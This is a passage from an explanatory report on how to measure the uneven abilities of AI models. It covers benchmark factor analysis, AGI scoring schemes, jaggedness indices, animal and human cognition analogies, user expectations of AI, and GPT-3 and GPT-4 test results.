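| Model C | 60 | 30 | 55 | 0 |
| Model D | 75 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| Model E | 90 | 90 | 70 | 0 |

The first three columns correlate at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and their first component explains 89% of the variance, which most researchers would call a strong general factor. Every model fails the task in the last column, which any six-year-old can do. Because that column has no variance, its correlation with the others is undefined, and the analyst has to drop it. Adding a child who scored 0, 0, 0 and 100 would make the last column correlate negatively with the other three.

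Real results have come close to this. People found ActiveVision's picture puzzles easy, but every model without tools mostly failed them. The usual way of making a test reliable can also remove such cases before the analysis begins. Ilić and Gignac, for example, left out some questions because models with higher total scores were no more likely to get them right. The analysis also misses abilities that no benchmark covers. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) proves that a set of *k* benchmarks can capture at most *k* independent dimensions of ability.

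The Epoch Capabilities Index would include the finger-counting task but rate it extremely hard, because its scale measures difficulty for AI rather than for people. That rating may later fall, since Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero. The ARC-AGI-3 games were such a benchmark at launch, and models soon did far better on them.

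A single index is still a good way to compare models, including models that were never run on the same test. Anthropic uses its own version to judge whether its progress is speeding up. In a statement quoted in a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company placed Claude Opus 4.7 about one point above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which is within the usual error. But a user can't tell from a higher index which tasks the newer model will fail, or whether a person would find those tasks easy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who argue that many benchmark runs are unnecessary, still point out that finding this out requires testing the model on the tasks themselves.

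## Measuring AI against people, on one scale or as a profile

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models with one another, but a claim that AI has reached "human level" compares them with people, and one number may not be enough for that. Morris and colleagues compare Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tests. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model solved 13.2 of the 15 problems and the average contestant 6.24. On ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles, the model scored 41% and the average person 64.2%. The item response formula predicts that whoever has the higher ability will do better on every item, so it can't fit both results with one ability score for the model and one for people.

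A single number can still summarize such results, but only with a rule for how much each result counts. Some theorists have tried to derive that rule from a definition of intelligence. Others report a profile instead, but they still need such a rule to produce a total.

### Universal intelligence and learning efficiency

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure of an agent *π* adds up its results in every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate:

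Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The formula does not include anything specific to people, so in principle it could be used to rank a person, a chess program and a language model without favoring any of them.

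Nobody can compute the score, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language, since an environment with a short program in one language may need a longer one in another. An environment that needs a long program has almost no effect on the total, however much people care about it.

The learning efficiency that Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure has a formula of its own, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can produce skill at almost any one task by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice, so the formula divides by both. Roughly, the score is an average over tasks of

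difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two players start with the same knowledge and one reaches a given standard at a new card game after five hands while the other takes 5,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He limits the comparison to the kinds of tasks people can do, so the scale is explicitly a human one.

ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score puts part of this idea into practice, but it depends on choices about how to calculate it. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human to model actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% instead of 50%. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* quotes a critic who complained at the launch that the method was designed to produce low scores. A more basic problem is that the score counts only experience inside the game and ignores everything the model learned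 in pretraining, which Chollet's definition would put in the denominator. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result therefore shows that it learns these games in about as few moves as people do, but not that it learns as efficiently overall.

### Ten domains from human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from a profile of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through more than a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

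The definition has ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and divides each domain into narrower tasks. One task in long-term memory storage is to repeat an address the user mentioned earlier that day. One reasoning task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which the test-taker must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone. The definition has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and two graders may arrive at different totals.

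| Share of the points available in each domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
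| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models got zero for long-term memory storage because they couldn't remember in one conversation what had happened in another. They also lost points on retrieval because they often made things up. The domain scores also hide differences between skills within a domain. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, musical judgment or telling similar speech sounds apart.

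In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the 57% is GPT-5's score, not that of the best systems of late 2026. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, and Hiscott (2025) forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### How much the total depends on its design

The total depends heavily on which domains are included. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that a standard list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI definition, has 16 broad abilities. The definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded them deliberately, to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. If those six counted equally with the other domains and GPT-5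 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall from 57% to 36%. McGrew's list also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, and merging those two domains in the definition would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with taking its domains from a theory that the definition's proponents can't revise to suit an AI system. But the paper objects that they still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains, what kinds of memory to allow and how to combine the results.

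The rules about memory matter most for current products. A harness that saves notes to a file might let a model recall yesterday's grocery list, which would raise its score for long-term storage without any change to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their main example is loading a huge amount of text into a model's working memory because it can't store anything permanently. This is expensive and breaks down when a job takes days or weeks. Their objection is reasonable for the methods of 2025. It would be weaker against a system whose external memory worked as well as human memory, and the dispute would then resemble the one over harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

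### Three verdicts on one profile

Even people who accept the ten domain scores can disagree about how close GPT-5 is to human level, because the answer depends on how they combine the scores.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten domains | 27% | 57% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 0% |
| Domains with at least 90% | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Domains with at least 50% | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

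GPT-5's average score across the ten domains is more than halfway to AGI and double GPT-4's. Its lowest domain score is zero, as GPT-4's was two years earlier. It passes either three or five of the ten domains, depending on the pass mark.

An average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, which suits a user who can choose which tasks to give the system. The lowest score suits a job that needs every ability at once, and a count of the abilities that pass some threshold suits cases where an ability is useless below it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but they use an average, which doesn't fit that comparison well. They acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the profile along with the score.

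Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on the generalized mean of the domain scores *s*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the *n*th root), and at −1 the harmonic mean. For an early version of the GPT-5 profile, which averaged 58%, Fourati got a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. Fourati proposes averaging *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

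These lower figures are partly arbitrary, even though they look stricter. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth of a full score. Using one-hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%, although nobody could tell those two levels of memory apart in practice. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because ARC-AGI-2 tests only a small part of what the ten domains cover.

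In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd finds the label "AGI" confusing. Calling Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI draws attention to how much more general it was than earlier systems, but it was still worse than people at some things and better at others.

### Scales of cognitive demand

A profile is more useful if it can predict which tasks a system will fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a profile in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They first rated what each question requires on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. They separately measured how easily a model could guess the answer.

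In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Guidelines describe each level with three examples. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

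A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on every other scale are no higher than that level. This result doesn't change when researchers add other models to the study, unlike an estimate from factor analysis.

These profiles can explain results that seem contradictory about whether a model can reason. A 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad-style test. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were all between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, respectively, while the hard OlymMATH problems demand about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA, a graduate science test, demands less reasoning than the easier part of OlymMATH, but the model did worse on it because it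 also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate a model's chance of success from a question's ratings. When they compared a question the model got right with one it got wrong, the program gave a higher chance to the one the model got right 84% of the time on average, 81% on kinds of task it hadn't seen and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model they trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. A model's average accuracy can't distinguish between the questions, because it assigns them all the same chance. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% "accuracy", but the matching figure in the paper, 0.882 for GPT-4o, appears to be the rate of correct comparisons, not the share of correct predictions.

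Zhou and colleagues chose different scales from Hendrycks and colleagues. In a 2025 preprint of their paper, they wrote that working memory and processing speed are meaningful for people but reveal little about AI systems. Those two domains make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. Without them, GPT-5 would score 62.5%.

The method has weaknesses as a measure of jaggedness. It covers only text, and the 15 models in the study include none newer than OpenAI's o1 and its contemporaries. It also works least well for very uneven systems. Suppose a question requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, and a model that is excellent at mathematics gets it wrong because it lacks the scientific knowledge. The failure lowers the model's mathematics score but not its science score, because mathematics is the question's highest demand. A model with an ability of 4.5 on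 one scale and 3 on another is also uneven only if the levels on the two scales are equally demanding, which the agreement between raters doesn't establish.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues proposed in January 2026 to measure how uneven an AI's abilities are. The first step is to choose a list of tasks, and they describe three ways to do it. A list of cognitive abilities would need only ten or twenty categories, but it is unclear how well these predict usefulness, and a list of human abilities may omit skills that only machines have. Practical skills such as coding are easier for users to interpret, but there are too many of them, with about 14,000 in one European database. A list drawn from what people actually use AI for would interest policymakers, though it would keep changing and always be somewhat out of date.

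The next step is to put every task on a human scale. If a model scores *x*, and people have a mean of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ* (a measure of how widely their scores spread), the model's score becomes

*z*′ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*))

A value of 1 means one standard deviation above the human mean. The limit *C*, which might be 3, clips extreme values so that one vastly superhuman skill, such as a calculator's arithmetic, doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across *N* tasks, where *z̄*′ is their average:

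*J* = √(Σ(*z*′ − *z̄*′)² / *N*)

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two scores. Morris and colleagues used AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1 as an illustration, not as recommended tests. On AIME, the human mean is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.2 becomes (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, the human mean is 64.2% and the standard deviation is 22.8 points, so its 41% becomes (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on AIME and 75% on ARC-AGI-1. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a hypothetical model with perfect scores.

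| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

Morris and colleagues interpret the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 as a sign that Gemini's abilities were becoming smoother. They suggest tracking *J* across model generations, partly to warn of safety problems.

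### Ceilings, tasks and comparison groups

A model with perfect scores on both tests should not count as jagged, but its *J* is 0.47. The tests cause this because a perfect AIME score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human mean, while a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is only 1.57 above the mean for that test. People's scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are higher and more spread out relative to the maximum. The model could reach a *J* of zero only if its AIME score fell to about 11.7 problems out of 15.

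Ceilings also explain part of the fall in *J* between the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored so close to the maximum in mathematics that its successor could gain at most 0.51 there, compared with 2.59 in visual reasoning, so almost any large improvement would have lowered *J*. The best current models are close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, so their *J* on this pair of tests would mostly reflect the tests' ceilings.

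One way to fix this is to set the limit *C* at the lowest ceiling among the tests, which here is 1.57. Perfect scores then give a *J* of zero, and the two Gemini models get 1.29 and 0.55, so the newer one is still smoother. However, the index then leaves out any difference in mathematics above 11.7 problems, which is where the strongest models differ. Using harder tests would be better, if researchers could keep finding them.

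The choice of tasks matters just as much. If two more mathematics tests were added to the original pair, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 1.99 on each, its *J* would fall from 1.50 to 1.30 with no change to the model. A developer could make a model look less jagged by adding several tests that measure the same strength.

The human scores in the example come from two very different groups. AIME contestants qualified through earlier contests, while the puzzle scores come from LeGris and colleagues' online participants. The 64.2% also includes puzzles that people solved on a third attempt, which models don't get. Using people's two-attempt average of 60.2% with the same standard deviation would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's *J* to 1.42.

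Replacing the AIME contestants with ordinary adults would have a bigger effect. Most adults would solve very few of the problems, so the model's mathematics score would almost certainly hit the limit of 3, and *J* would rise to 2.01. Morris and colleagues allow either experts or typical adults as the comparison group, depending on the purpose, so two careful reports on the same model and tests could give very different values of *J*.

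## What the study of people and animals says about judging an uneven mind

Jaggedness is measured against human abilities, so most animals are jagged too. Psychologists have spent more than a century judging animals, infants and patients whose abilities don't follow the usual human pattern. They made many of the mistakes that people now make about AI, and some of the methods they developed to avoid them also work on machines.

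### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) described a test in which a chimpanzee did better than university students. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Random touching would succeed once in 120 attempts. When the numerals stayed visible for 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu succeeded about 79% of the time, roughly as often as at 650 milliseconds. The students succeeded about 80% of the time at 650 milliseconds but only about 40% at 210, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*.

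But the comparison was unfair. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, pointed out that Ayumu had practiced the task over many sessions before the final measurements, while the students had not practiced at all. When two people did practice, they became as accurate as Ayumu.

Ayumu may still have an advantage with longer lists. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, turned the task into an online game that attracted about 170 players. Sixty-six of them came within 5% of Ayumu's score on five numerals, although their version was easier because the numerals always ran from 1 without gaps. With nine numerals, people succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, while chimpanzees in other reports scored about 80% with eight. The median player completed just 24 trials, so practice could explain part of this gap too.

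Even if the advantage is real, it is narrow. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student on the same test. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews a wider range of experiments and concludes that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, compared with about seven for adult humans. It puts chimpanzees' working memory at the level of a child of four or five.

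### Birds that store seeds

Four related bird species in the mountains of northern Arizona bury pine seeds in autumn and dig them up later. Clark's nutcrackers and pinyon jays depend on these stores to survive the winter. Western scrub jays and Mexican jays live lower down, where winters are milder, and need the stores much less. In *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, Balda and Kamil therefore predicted that nutcrackers and pinyon jays would remember places better than the other two species.

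In one experiment, birds of four species hid seeds in sand-filled holes in the floor of a room and came back to find them up to 250 days later. Each seed was in one of six open holes, so a bird that dug at random would make 2.5 mistakes on average before finding it. As predicted, nutcrackers and pinyon jays made fewer mistakes than the other two species.

To check whether nutcrackers are just better at laboratory tests in general, researchers gave the same birds two almost identical tests on a computer screen. In one, a bird saw a red or green spot and later had to peck the color it hadn't seen. In the other, it had to peck the spot in the new location. Nutcrackers were far better than all three jay species at remembering locations. They were among the worst at remembering colors, although the differences between species were small enough to be due to chance.

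Other results are less clear. Gould-Beierle found that pinyon jays and scrub jays did better than nutcrackers in a maze experiment (*A comparison of four corvid species*, 2000). *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* calls the early comparisons between species equivocal, partly because the species also differ in their bodies. Comparing members of one species avoids this problem. Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues tracked 227 wild mountain chickadees and found that those with better spatial memory lived longer (*Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, 2024).

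### Savants and brain injuries

Some people's abilities are much more uneven than average. Savants have a developmental disability alongside an outstanding skill, often in music, drawing or naming the weekday of any date. The artist Stephen Wiltshire, whose language developed late, can draw complex, accurate cityscapes from memory.

Brain injuries can also remove one ability and spare another. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but from day to day he still got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror.

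A single case like this doesn't prove that two abilities are separate, because the one the patient lost may be more demanding. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, a pair of patients with opposite losses. For example, some patients can't recognize familiar faces but recognize objects well, while a patient known as C.K. had great trouble recognizing objects but recognized faces normally. Likewise, if one AI model does badly on a test, the test may just be hard, but two models with opposite strengths on the same two tests are good evidence that the tests require different abilities.

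### Where the analogies break down

Savants and patients like Molaison are exceptions. Across the population, scores on different mental tests correlate positively, so someone who does well at one demanding task will probably be above average at others. Read and colleagues cite research in which working memory at age five predicted schoolwork six years later better than IQ did.

AI models' scores on different tests also correlate, but only when models are compared with one another. A model that is better than most people at mathematics may still be worse than nearly all of them at tracing a tangled rope.

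Animals' strengths fit the way they live, so a biologist who learns that a bird stores food can predict that it has good spatial memory. A language model's nearest counterpart to a habitat is its training, which developers rarely describe in full, so its strengths are harder to predict this way. The analogy with brain injury is weaker still, because an injury removes an ability the person had, while a model that can't read a clock may never have been able to.

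### Clever Hans and Morgan's dog

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. Investigators found no fraud. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was reliable only when the questioner knew the answer and was visible to him. People made tiny movements without realizing it when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw those movements. Pfungst's control is now standard in animal research. Researchers keep the task the same, remove the suspected cue and see whether the ability disappears.

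AI systems can also succeed by using an unintended cue. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a neural network that accurately sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers were more common in the training photographs of malignant lesions. A Clever Hans control would test the network on the same lesions with the rulers removed. The paired car wash questions, in which a small edit removes the need for the car, serve the same purpose.

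Morgan's canon, which the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894, is a rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one can explain its behavior. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched the dog push his head through the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then gradually get quicker at it. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

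The canon is harder to apply to AI, because it is not always clear which explanation is simpler. Memorizing seems simpler than reasoning, but a model that answered a million sums from memory would have to store a million answers, while one that had learned to add would need only a short procedure. The canon also protects only against overestimating ability. Researchers who always prefer the lower explanation will sometimes deny an ability that an animal really has, an error the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial.

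### Ability and test results

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction for language in 1965. Hans performed well without competence in arithmetic. Someone can also have an ability that a test fails to bring out.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives an example of such a test. A base model, which has had only pretraining, may be unable to answer in the format a false-belief test requires. Asked where Sally will look for the marble that Anne moved, it might continue the story instead of answering. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities it assigns to "basket" and "box". If it favors "basket", where Sally left the marble, it may be keeping track of what Sally believes. It might also favor "basket" because the story mentions the basket first,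 so this success needs a control as well. In a version where Sally watches Anne move the marble, a model that tracks her beliefs should switch to "box".

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to people and machines and called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which both face similar constraints. For example, an image classifier may have to give a meaningless pattern one of its fixed labels, while a person can say it is meaningless. A fairer test would make people choose from the same labels.

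Unequal preparation can be just as misleading, as in Ayumu's case. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants often get instructions and practice trials when models get neither. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind found this imbalance in a study of sentences with nested clauses, where people had seemed better than language models. When he gave large models a short prompt containing less material than the people's training, the models did better than the people.

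The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for overlooking or dismissing a machine's ability because it doesn't work in a recognizably human way. The term also covers holding machines to standards that people wouldn't meet. In Opper's survey, for example, many people also got the car wash question wrong.

The distinction can excuse too much if people blame every failure on the test. One safeguard is Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, described in *Just aware enough* (2026). Under this definition, a model has a capability if, in suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. Anyone defending the model then has to specify those conditions and show that it reliably succeeds in them. The capability will still be of little help to users if those conditions never occur in ordinary use.

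### What people infer from one answer

Most users form an opinion of an AI system from a few answers, without any controls. They also tend to expect it to be about equally good across topics. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions and guessed how another person or an AI system had done. Before seeing any results, they expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions out of 12 right than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less across topics than a person's.

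In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people revise such expectations. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

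Most people didn't change their estimates when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers began selecting pairs that were more likely to change them. A small language model could learn to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also expected models to be more consistent than they were. After a model correctly tracked players changing positions on a soccer team, people became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, but it got that one wrong.

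Such inferences can lead users to get a smaller share of correct answers from a better model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. If users give the first model only arithmetic, it is always right. If they assume the second can do all mathematics and divide their questions equally among the three subjects, it is right only two-thirds of the time.

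To look for this effect in eight real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's predicted beliefs with the formula

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's belief that it will, and *α* is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. They averaged this over questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. It makes sense to use the model if *b* is at least 50% when *α* is 1, or at least 99% when *α* is 99. GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at 99% (0.379). People who saw it answer well became more confident about other questions, including ones it would get wrong.

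The study's data show a reversal at 99%, but it is very small, since the best model, Alpaca, scored only 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong. The two scores imply that people's confidence averaged roughly 63% on GPT-4's mistakes and 61% on Alpaca's. The study is better evidence that people generalize in predictable ways than that stronger models are worse for cautious users.

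### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that AI finds the same problems hard as they do. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was 82% accurate on the study's 414 school mathematics problems, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. For each percentage point harder a problem was for people, participants lowered their prediction for another person by 0.65 points and their prediction for ChatGPT by 0.32, though the correct adjustment for ChatGPT was zero.

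In another experiment, 117 participants each chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI. People succeeded on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. With an equal mix, giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for always using the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chat assistant, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

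A newer experiment complicates this account. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error in ten diagrams to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unhumanlike pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. In this experiment, errors on simple diagrams were about as easy to notice as errors on complex ones.

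Real users have more trouble learning the pattern because they switch between tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant whose accuracy differed across grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points higher that people estimated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted.

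### Four errors of inference

A common error is to infer general ability from a system's best performance. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practicing chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with draggable pieces, but the positions they set up were often illegal. In one, it was White's turn even though Black was already in check. A novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces but would have made sure that the exercises worked. Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to fix this particular problem.

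People make the reverse error when they take a system's worst answer as proof that it has no ability. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot whose answers are mostly very useful. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on baby food, but only the baby food advice seems absurd. Of the parents who saw absurd mistakes, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more reasonable ones. A bizarre answer would be a good reason to leave a human adviser, but parents could learn no more about Dewey from one than from an ordinary mistake.

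It is also a mistake to assume that a task is easy for machines because people find it easy. In 1966 Seymour Papert planned for MIT students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer, but getting machines to see took decades longer.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that early success at a narrow task is the start of a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell makes a similar point and quotes Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Programs at the time worked only in closed domains such as checkers.

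Dreyfus's argument shows that a narrow success is weak evidence of how close a system is to general intelligence. It doesn't show that general intelligence is far off, or that a particular method can't reach it. Chess programs improved until one beat the world champion in 1997, but they still could only play chess. A language model that writes code can also translate, summarize and answer medical questions, so its progress is much less narrow. Whether it is on a path to general intelligence depends on whether its weakest abilities improve along with its strongest ones.

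## How strengths and weaknesses moved from GPT-3 to the models of late 2026

Six years of test results show roughly whether language models' weakest abilities improved along with their strongest. The comparison is rough because few tests stayed in use long enough to cover every generation of models.

### GPT-3: fluent prose and bad sums

By 2020, GPT-3 could write convincing prose. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), about 80 Americans tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from ones written by people. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. GPT-3 also got 65.2% of the analogy questions from an old version of the SAT right, compared with 57% for the average college applicant.

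GPT-3 was much worse at arithmetic. After seeing examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), its accuracy dropped to 25.5% with four digits and 9.3% with five. Occasional slips can't explain such a steep drop, because if each digit had the same independent chance of being wrong, 80% accuracy with three digits would imply about 69% with five. Carrying from one column to the next works the same way in longer sums, so GPT-3 had probably not learned the method, or couldn't apply it without writing out the steps.

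GPT-3's results on word games were just as odd. When Brown and colleagues put a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 66.9% of the time, but neither it nor any of the smaller models could reverse a word spelled backward. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models of that period had below 10% accuracy on competition mathematics problems, even after extra training on such problems.

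### GPT-4: a pass in law and a guesser's score in mathematics

Three years later, GPT-4 passed many professional exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts its score on a simulated bar exam at 298 out of 400 (about the 90th percentile of test-takers), compared with 213 (about the 10th percentile) for GPT-3.5.

The 90th percentile overstated GPT-4's performance on the bar exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups. GPT-4 scored at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July, and at the 45th percentile of those who qualified as attorneys. On the written parts alone, it scored at the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys. It still did much better than GPT-3.5.

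GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for students in tenth grade and below. The contest has 25 multiple-choice questions with five options each, and a right answer earns six points, so guessing earns 30 points on average. GPT-4 scored 30 and GPT-3.5 scored 36. Both scored lower than a blank answer sheet, which would earn 37.5 points because each unanswered question is worth 1.5. GPT-4 scored 60 on the AMC 12, which is for older students, but with so few questions the difference between its two scores could be due to chance.

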